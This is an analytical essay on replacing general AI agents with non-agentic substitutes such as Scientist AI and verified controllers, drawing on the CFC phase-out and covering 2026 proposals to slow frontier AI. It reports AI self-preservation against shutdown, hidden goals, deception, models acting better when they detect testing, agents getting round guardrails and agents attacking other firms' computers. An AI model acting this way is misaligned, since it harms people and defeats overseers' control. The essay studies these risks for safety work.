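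Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the risk of losing control of AI to how developers train agents. Developers reward a system for results but cannot write down everything they would object to, so the system may satisfy the stated goal in a harmful way. It may also learn a different goal that happened to produce the right behaviour in training. Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it by continuing to run, so the agent has a reason to avoid being shut down. Opinions on the probability of a catastrophe vary widely. The paper cites surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the probability above 10 per cent if anyone builds AI that surpasses humans.

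People want AI to answer questions, make scientific discoveries, write software and carry out whole jobs unsupervised. As with refrigerators, the range of possible substitutes depends on how broadly one describes the function. If a company wants a worker that does the accounts unattended, only an agent will do. If it wants accounts without errors, a program that points out mistakes to a bookkeeper may be enough. And if the goal is a treatment for a disease, human chemists could develop one using a system that only predicts which molecules will work.

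### Tools, services and specialised systems

In a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would do the calculations an agent would do but not act on the results. His example was Google Maps, which shows the driver a good route and lets them decide whether to take it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, could together supply what people want from a general agent, including the development of new AI, without any single system that pursues long-range goals. Neither work came with a new system, though plenty of software already fitted Karnofsky's description.

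Specialised scientific systems are the only kind of substitute already in wide use. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It can outperform any human at this task and still pose little risk of escaping control, because it can't do anything else. Bengio's 2025 paper argues that most research stays within one field, so specialised systems may be enough for now. It also suggests that some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, could be safe enough if their abilities are limited, though several narrow systems might collude. Narrow systems can still be misused. For example, one that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help people make poisons as well as avoid them.

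The physicist Anthony Aguirre made a broader case for tools in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the danger lies in combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that developers should build systems that lack at least one of the three. For example, a highly intelligent general system could answer questions without acting autonomously, and a self-driving car could be autonomous without being general. Many such tools already exist. Aguirre did not expect them to displace general agents by themselves, and he also called for limits on developers' computing power.

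### Systems checked against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors including Bengio, proposes a different approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

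On an electricity grid, for example, the world model would calculate how the grid's frequency responds when a power station starts or stops, and the specification would set how far the frequency may drift. An AI could propose any schedule, but the operator would use only those that the verifier had passed. The AI would run the grid without being free to take unchecked actions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a programme on this idea, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million and put Dalrymple in charge.

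The proof's reliability depends on how accurate the world model is. Engineers have good equations for a power grid, but nobody has equations for how a society will respond to a piece of advice. Bengio and colleagues note that methods that rely on an explicit model do best in games and simulations, where the model is given, and have generally done worse where a system has to learn it. This approach therefore looks most promising for machines and infrastructure, and least promising for the open-ended office work that companies want general agents to do.

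### Scientist AI

Bengio, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, has since concentrated on a general-purpose substitute, which his 2025 paper calls Scientist AI. Bengio and his co-authors divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). A fully paralysed person, for example, may be brilliant but cannot act on the world. They claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate probabilities. It would therefore be non-agentic, meaning that it is built to answer or predict without pursuing goals or taking actions of its own.

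The 2025 design has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The paper compares this division to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large neural network. A system that has the rules of Go can generate as many practice games as it needs. The hope is that a system with good theories of the world could similarly generate much of its own training data.

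Scientist AI is also supposed to weigh several theories at once. Suppose two theories fit the evidence equally well, but a drug is harmless under one and has a 20 per cent chance of damaging the liver under the other. A system that settled on the first theory would call the drug safe. Scientist AI should average the two and report a risk of 10 per cent.

Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so simpler theories get more weight. This is the basis for the argument that hidden goals are unlikely to emerge. A theory that needed ten extra bits to encode a goal would start out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable, and a working plan to deceive people would need far more bits than that.

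For research, Scientist AI would suggest experiments for people to carry out. It would rank them by how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, so an experiment for which two theories predict opposite results would rank above one for which they predict the same result. Calculating this ranking requires no preference about how an experiment turns out.

When the proposal appeared, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Bengio then founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the proposal. In *Introducing LawZero*, he says he did so because of growing evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in current models.

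### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. It has no goals at that stage, but it learns to continue the writing of people who have them, some of whom are lying or mistaken. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's plain-language overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, whereas Scientist AI should learn only that many people had made it.

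LawZero would do this by rewriting the training data, a step it calls contextualisation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a particular source said at a particular time.

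| Original | How the data records it | What the system still has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" | The Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "Red is the best colour" | A named person said this | Whether that person prefers red |
| A thermometer reading | The reading itself, as a fact | Nothing about the reading |

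Whenever a source claims X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible causes of the claim. It can then weigh sources by how closely their claims follow the truth. Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that its maker would say it works is 90 per cent if it does and 60 per cent if it doesn't, so the maker's claim raises the probability that the drug works only to 60 per cent. The chance that an independent laboratory would report success is 80 per cent if the drug works and 10 per cent if it doesn't, so its report would then raise the probability from 60 to 92 per cent. A user who asks whether the drug works should get the 92 per cent figure, not a prediction of what somebody would say about the drug.

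Direct measurements are scarce outside science and mathematics, so a system might learn that "X is true" means something like "most experts would accept X". That would usually give the right answer but fail where experts are wrong. The 2026 paper argues that the truth is the better explanation, because one fact can account for both measurements and what many different people say. It treats this as an assumption that needs testing, for instance by checking that the system answers consistently when a question is reworded or translated. But a system that had learned "what experts would accept" could pass many of those tests too. The paper also acknowledges that a network might hold information it cannot put into words, which no question would bring out.

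In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same idea, Bengio makes the stronger claim that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. He said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that training an honest system only requires changing the training objective and the way developers process the data. Much of this work is unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but gives no completed procedure for it, and the full design requires training a new model from scratch.

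### Consequence invariance

Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If developers repeatedly kept whichever version of the system had the best record after release, they would favour versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts. They could eventually, without intending to, produce a system that steers events.

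LawZero calls training without this feedback "consequence invariance". Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward, rank or select it because of what its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning based on real-world results, in which a system learns from rewards for what its actions bring about. It also excludes choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, so developers would have to give up an obvious way of improving a product. Outcomes seen after release can be added to the data for a later model, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

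The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own forecasts. A user could ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system announces a 5 per cent risk, and how likely if it announces 90 per cent. Either forecast might prove accurate once announced. In the 2026 paper, a separate program that people can inspect, rather than the predictor, chooses between them by a stated rule, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits to the least.

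The formal definition uses symmetry. For example, a marker might move left or right along a line at random, with forecasts slightly changing the odds. If nothing in the data distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat the two directions as mirror images. It cannot push the marker towards a point five steps to the right of its current position, because symmetry would equally require it to push towards the point five steps to the left. But it could hold the marker at zero, which is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many kinds of steering but leaves others possible, as the paper acknowledges.

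### LawZero's main result

The paper's central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers first name a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety filter has screened them, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set amount. The theorem says:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

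Developers start from untrained networks, whose connections have random strengths. If these networks are grouped by how large their errors are, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

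The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of every group is at most C × R, so the dangerous share across all the groups is also at most C × R. Showing that C and R are small is hard, and the paper's arguments for this are informal.

The paper argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 people, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only to illustrate the scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

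That is fortunate, because a neural network's errors are often related. One gap in what it has learned, such as underestimating the harm of flattery, could produce thousands of these errors at once. The theorem would still hold, but R could be far larger than in the example. According to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks commonly vary.

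The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, and it distinguishes this training from training that rewards results. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Random networks almost never predict well, so developers cannot simply sample untrained networks and count the dangerous ones at the low levels of error that matter most. According to the paper, a search could disprove a proposed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the value right.

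A second argument in the paper does not rely on C and R. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal answer to every question given its data, and it will then be as safe as an ideal predictor. This also depends on assumptions, chiefly that the data is good enough for an ideal predictor to recognise the hazards and that the filter works over a long series of answers. Neither argument covers deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero (2026) acknowledges most of these limits in its press release, but also states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

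The paper bases its case on theory but proposes experiments, such as retraining an existing language model on contextualised data to see whether it becomes safer and reasons better. LawZero's list of published papers also includes an experiment in which a language model, Qwen3-32B, could tell apart two kinds of random disturbance to its internal workings. That result is relevant to whether models can detect that they are in training, but it does not test the predictor. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work on Scientist AI as under way, with much left to do. Bengio is more confident than this record suggests. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported in January that Bengio's new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin".

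### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone else can build an agent that uses a predictor for its intelligence. A short program could query the predictor about which of a hundred actions is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query and repeat. LawZero's predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the program could store one. Karnofsky's tool can be made into an agent in a similar way, since a program that displays the best action needs little change to carry it out.

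Bengio's 2025 paper describes this loop and accepts that someone could build it, on purpose or by accident. Its main proposed safeguard is a second copy of Scientist AI that checks each question and answer, and refuses when the estimated risk of harm is too high. The paper adds that technical measures cannot solve the problem alone, and calls for security around the system, regulation and international treaties.

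Fornasiere and colleagues propose a more specific restriction. They would limit access to the system and let the public ask only factual questions, not questions about what an agent would do. This would stop a user from asking how an expert chemist would make a drug in the user's position. Taken literally, the rule would also stop a shop from asking how customers would respond to a higher price. It might not stop the loop, because a user could avoid mentioning an agent by asking how likely a certain email is to lead to a sale.

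These controls could work well while a responsible organisation runs the system, but they would do little against someone who stole a copy or built their own, because they could leave out the filter. Low-enriched reactor fuel has a similar weakness, because the ability to make it brings a country closer to a bomb.

An agent built in this way would still differ from one whose goals emerged in training. Its goal would be written in a program that people could read, and the predictions behind its actions would be honest if LawZero's argument is right. That should make hidden goals less likely but would not make the agent safe. If the program requests the plan most likely to succeed, that plan may include preventing anyone from interfering. The 2025 paper acknowledges that asking for plans could bring back the danger of such subgoals even without a reward to maximise.

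Someone could also use a predictor to help design a more dangerous AI. The proposal for Scientist AI includes using it to help researchers find out whether safe superintelligent agents are possible and how to build them. The argument is that people may need such an agent for protection if someone else builds a dangerous one, and that advice from an honest predictor would be more trustworthy than advice from an agent with its own aims. That is a sensible reason to prefer the predictor as a research assistant. But some of what it discovered would probably be just as useful to people who cared less about safety, and it would be hard to build a filter that separates research on safe agents from research on dangerous ones.

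LawZero does not rule out agents. The 2026 paper says its guarantees do not preclude using the predictor in an agentic system, and it leaves the safety of such systems to future work. In the press release, LawZero says "agentic extensions" are a direction of its current research.

### Substitutes and safer agents

The same predictor is a substitute if a laboratory uses it instead of an agent to choose experiments, but a safety technology if a company uses it to screen the actions of an agent it still uses. It is then a safety technology in Sandberg's sense, like the lock on a nuclear weapon. Training an agent to follow human values, testing it before release and limiting which websites it can reach are also safety technologies. In the formal approach of Dalrymple and his co-authors, a verified controller that runs a grid in place of a general agent is a substitute, but a verifier attached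 to a general agent is a safety technology.

Much of what LawZero plans to offer first is meant to make other AI systems safer. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues intended to build a guardrail by adapting an existing language model. LawZero says on its home page that it wants to "make frontier systems safe by design", where frontier systems are the most capable ones. A good guardrail could prevent a lot of harm, but it could also lead companies to use more agents, because the agents would seem safer. The 2025 paper lists "enabling their safe deployment" as a purpose of the guardrail.

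The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the risk of harm if the system releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. It measures both in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. Raising that probability from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 0.7, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. But twenty answers that each added 0.1 would all pass, and if their effects accumulated, they would raise the risk from 1 to about 7 per cent. To address this, the paper suggests a total risk budget for a series of answers.

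The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true of an agent halfway through landing an aircraft. For such cases, the designers would have to choose a cautious default action in advance. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way round it. Developers would therefore have to improve the guardrail every time they improved the agent, and the agent's owner would have to keep the guardrail on even when it blocked something profitable.

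## Whether the pattern transfers to advanced AI

Scientist AI and the other proposed substitutes are candidates, much as HFC-134a was in 1976. HFC-134a ended up in refrigerators because it did nearly the same job as CFC-12, its makers could profit from it, and a treaty with an agreed measure of harm was taking CFC-12 off the market. All three conditions are harder to arrange for AI. But governments may have more control over AI, through the supply of computer chips, than they had over CFCs.

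### One product with many uses

AI companies sell general-purpose models. The same model can write software, answer legal questions and plan holidays, so nobody can describe its function as narrowly as "a fluid that boils at minus 30 degrees". Methyl bromide and asbestos also had many uses, and people replaced them one use at a time. Specialised systems could replace general agents in the same way, starting with jobs such as reading medical scans.

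Every brake lining made without asbestos meant less asbestos dust, but if hospitals replace a general AI agent, the same agent still works for banks, and the danger of losing control of it may be almost as great as before. Replacing it in some uses could still help by making it less profitable. Suppose a general agent costs $10 billion to develop and would earn $2 billion from each of ten uses. If specialised systems took over six of them, the other four would bring in $8 billion, and the developer would lose money. Investors might fund the agent anyway, hoping for uses nobody has thought of yet.

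### Whether tools can compete with agents

In the earlier cases, the size of the performance gap between the old technology and its substitute matched the outcome of the phase-out fairly well. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that this gap would be large between AI agents and systems like Karnofsky's tool AI, which advise people and leave every action to them. Waiting for a person to approve each action takes time, so Gwern expected companies that let their AI act to outcompete those that don't. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to study, how long to think and when to search a database. A system trained to make these choices well should therefore beat a system trained only to predict, even at answering questions.

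The economic disadvantage of a supervised tool depends on the job. Suppose a task takes 100 steps of one minute each, and a person needs five minutes to approve a step. An unsupervised agent finishes in 100 minutes and a supervised tool in 600. If the person checks only every tenth step, the tool takes 150 minutes. A bank might accept that delay for large payments, but a company writing routine software probably would not.

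The market has mostly gone the way Gwern expected. Language models began as text predictors, and developers have since trained them to act because it makes business sense and users want it, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest share offering in history.

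Agents may also widen the gap by speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that help depends on agents, a developer that gave them up would progress about half as fast as rivals that kept using them.

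The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring AI progress by skill at prediction. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), a second-hand account, gives OpenAI's scores (lower is better) as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. OpenAI links the latest improvement to large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics, so a pure predictor might be very capable. But Pachocki concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. Developers usually teach models to reason by rewarding successful answers, which is close to what Gwern had in mind.

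Nobody can yet say how large the gap would be for Scientist AI, because LawZero's case for it is still mostly theoretical. The law could narrow the gap by making owners pay for the damage their agents cause. MyJoyOnline reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases in which their agents attacked other companies' computers. If owners were liable for such attacks, some would prefer a system that cannot act, much as lawsuits helped push American companies to abandon asbestos. But lawsuits come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

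### Who would profit from a substitute

DuPont could afford to give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business and it expected to profit from the substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, mostly sell general models. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

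The companies have the data centres and staff to build a substitute. If a law banned general agents but allowed predictors, they could sell predictors to the same customers, though probably for less. They would also have trouble keeping the design to themselves, since LawZero has published the theory behind it. The chemical producers neglected propane and isobutane for a similar reason. Greenpeace could fund a few prototype refrigerators itself, but training an AI model that competes with the best costs vastly more.

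More money is also at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compared the CFC market, worth about $10 billion a year around 1987, with the $4 trillion share value of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The first figure is yearly sales and the second is the value of a whole company, so the ratio of 400 between them is misleading. If the CFC business had been valued at ten times its yearly sales, it would have been worth $100 billion, or a fortieth of Nvidia. Scher's own rough estimate of the difference is similar, at one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 30 times.

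Scher also points out that, while a country that kept using CFCs after others stopped benefited, a country that builds a superintelligence it cannot control will be among the victims. If every government believed this, none would want to free-ride. But a government that thinks the risk is small, or that a rival will build superintelligence anyway, still has a reason to continue.

### Measuring the hazard

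The Montreal Protocol weighted each gas by its ozone-depletion potential, which stays nearly the same from year to year. For AI, the easiest thing to count is the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh as many after three years, so a fixed limit on operations would allow more capable models each year.

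Pachocki's metric, perplexity, avoids this problem because it measures the trained model. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. If it always gives the right word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so OpenAI's published scores, such as GPT-4's 0.91, must be on some other scale. If they are natural logarithms of perplexity, 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, and 0.8 means about 2.2.

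Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). A company could also stay within a perplexity limit while using reasoning techniques to build more capable agents.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers limits based on what models can do and wants a qualified government agency to set them. He has not proposed any values for these limits, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

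Training operations, perplexity and capability tests measure a system's ability, or what goes into it, but not how likely people are to lose control of the system. This is a particular problem for substitution, because a limit on ability would treat an agent and an equally capable Scientist AI alike. By contrast, HFC-134a had a clear advantage over CFC-12 in ozone-depletion potential.

### Limiting AI first, with chips as leverage

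A draft agreement by Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would halt the development of more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. People could keep using the AI they already have, so the agreement does not depend on inventing a substitute. In the model with twenty countries, a country that joined would give up the difference in value between today's AI and whatever would have come next. A shop that uses a current model to answer customers would lose little at first, but a patient whose disease only a more capable system could cure might lose a great deal.

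Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

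An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after two years a hidden group of sixteen could match that result in about five months. The draft therefore also restricts research into better AI methods, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

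Restricting chip sales could support an AI treaty as trade restrictions supported the phase-out of CFCs. Scher thinks about three factories make the essential part of nearly all AI chips, whereas about 15 manufacturers made ozone-depleting substances. CFC-12 was also fairly simple to make, so a country outside the treaty could build its own plant. Advanced chips require machines that hardly anyone knows how to build, many of which come from one Dutch company, ASML. Members of an AI treaty could therefore track new chips from the factory and refuse to sell them to countries outside it.

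The chips that companies already own resemble the stock of halon that airlines still draw on, and would be harder to control. Large data centres are easy to find because one H100 uses about as much power as a home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Scher is less confident about finding small ones. Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were running an existing model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. They could slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than running a model because training sends much more data between them. They could also repeat a sample of the work to check the owner's report. Research on both methods is at an early stage.

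The research ban might be the hardest part to enforce, but inspectors could interview many of the people who matter. Scher counts 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and perhaps 100,000 people if hardware firms and others are included. Sandberg found that bans affect research on a technology more than its use, because most researchers work openly and try to obey the law. Interviews and law-abiding researchers would not help much against a secret government project, or once AI systems do most of the research.

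### How long a substitute might take

Chemists who wanted to replace CFC-12 had 42 small molecules to consider and could estimate many of their properties in advance. Nobody can make such a list of AI designs, or calculate from a design whether the trained system will have goals of its own. AI is also harder to test, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, whereas HFC-134a is the same substance in a laboratory and a kitchen. In a November 2026 CBS News interview, *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio compares these models to drivers who slow down only where they know there are speed detectors.

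HFC-134a took about 15 years to go from the list of candidates to the market. If Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, took as long, it would be ready around 2040. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. The comparison is rough, and a successful design could spread much faster than a refrigerant because developers could run copies of it in existing data centres. Diplomacy was also slow. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's theory, and industrialised countries had nine more years to end most CFC production.

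It still makes sense to work on the substitute before anyone agrees to a limit. A laboratory can start without permission from its competitors or a foreign government, and even partial success would reduce what people have to give up under a later limit. But Bengio does not want governments to wait for it. He told CBS News that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had made him expect serious trouble sooner, and that LawZero had turned to goals it could reach earlier. He also called for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems, most urgently by dealing with the computing power used to train the next ones. He noted that governments acted quickly in the pandemic without spending a decade on a treaty.

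### The case for keeping powerful AI

Sandberg thinks people want powerful AI too much to give it up, so the most plausible course is to make it safe. He thinks it could multiply human capital indefinitely, and that confining it to harmless tasks would rule out many of its best uses. He considers controlling an AI system's motives more feasible than containing an unruly system. If controlling motives worked, nobody would have to accept an inferior substitute. But every developer would have to use the method and keep it working, and no reliable method exists yet. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get around the restrictions on leading models fairly easily.

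Anthropic's strategy similarly relies on the hope that rivals will copy careful practices if a leading company shows that they can succeed commercially. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also encourages the rivals to race towards superintelligence.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would make delay harmful. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. But a catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people, so a year's delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). Nobody knows how to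 measure that reduction, and people who disagree about restraint may just be guessing different numbers.

Amodei's other objection to stopping is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work, for instance by training on American models' answers. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it,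 partly because China is short of chips.

Rivalry with China is a weak argument against a slowdown of a few months but a stronger one against a long American slowdown without China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China. If it couldn't get one, he would have it resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

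### The 2026 proposals

Support for some kind of limit grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing progress. They said competition puts each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that there was still no formal agreement by August. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei and OpenAI both published more specific proposals on 30 November.

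| Proposal | Main limits | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | No training above 10²⁴ operations, restricted research | Coalition led by the United States and China |
| Amodei's proposed American law | No passing ability thresholds without matching safety; 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor | Government agency |
| Anthropic's voluntary measures | A 14-day wait of the same kind; training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks | Anthropic |
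| OpenAI's proposed industry standards | Limits on ability relative to people, rising as safety improves | Nobody named |

The voluntary measures have the weakness that Barrett's models would predict. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its next model or can check when training starts. Amodei wants the rules to be law because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

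The limits are also small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says the inadequacy of the 14-day wait left him almost speechless. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach extremely dangerous abilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, and the agency could extend those.

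The 1987 CFC limits were modest too, and Dugoua's patent counts suggest that they led to a great deal of research. Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, although smaller capabilities projects continued. These are the company's own figures, and they measure effort, not how much safer its models became.

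After 1987 chemical companies looked for products to replace CFCs, but Anthropic was trying to make the kind of AI it already built safer. Amodei's law would strengthen the incentive to do this, because a company that had reached a threshold would need better safety to go further. OpenAI's plan would too, because it requires safeguards before each step up in ability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Neither the law nor the plan would give a company much reason to develop a non-agentic substitute, unless the regulator accepted the lack of agency as evidence of safety.

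Limiting the agency of AI systems would create a clearer market for a substitute. Suppose a government announced in 2027 that, from 2030, the most capable systems could by law answer questions but not act without a person's approval. Companies would have three years to develop predictors for customers who would no longer be able to buy agents. But a short program can turn a predictor into an agent, so inspectors would have to monitor how people used these systems as well as how developers trained them.

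The MIRI draft could even delay the search for a substitute. Training a general predictor to rival today's leading models would probably take more than 10²⁴ operations, which the draft would prohibit, and it would restrict smaller monitored runs to approved methods. Its exceptions are for specialised systems, but Scientist AI is meant to be general. However, Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project could resume development once researchers have a long record of solving alignment problems.

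Governments could exempt work on non-agentic AI before then, but new training methods from this work might leak and help someone build a dangerous agent with fewer chips. The exemption would be easier to defend if the methods were of little use for building agents, but LawZero has not yet shown this.
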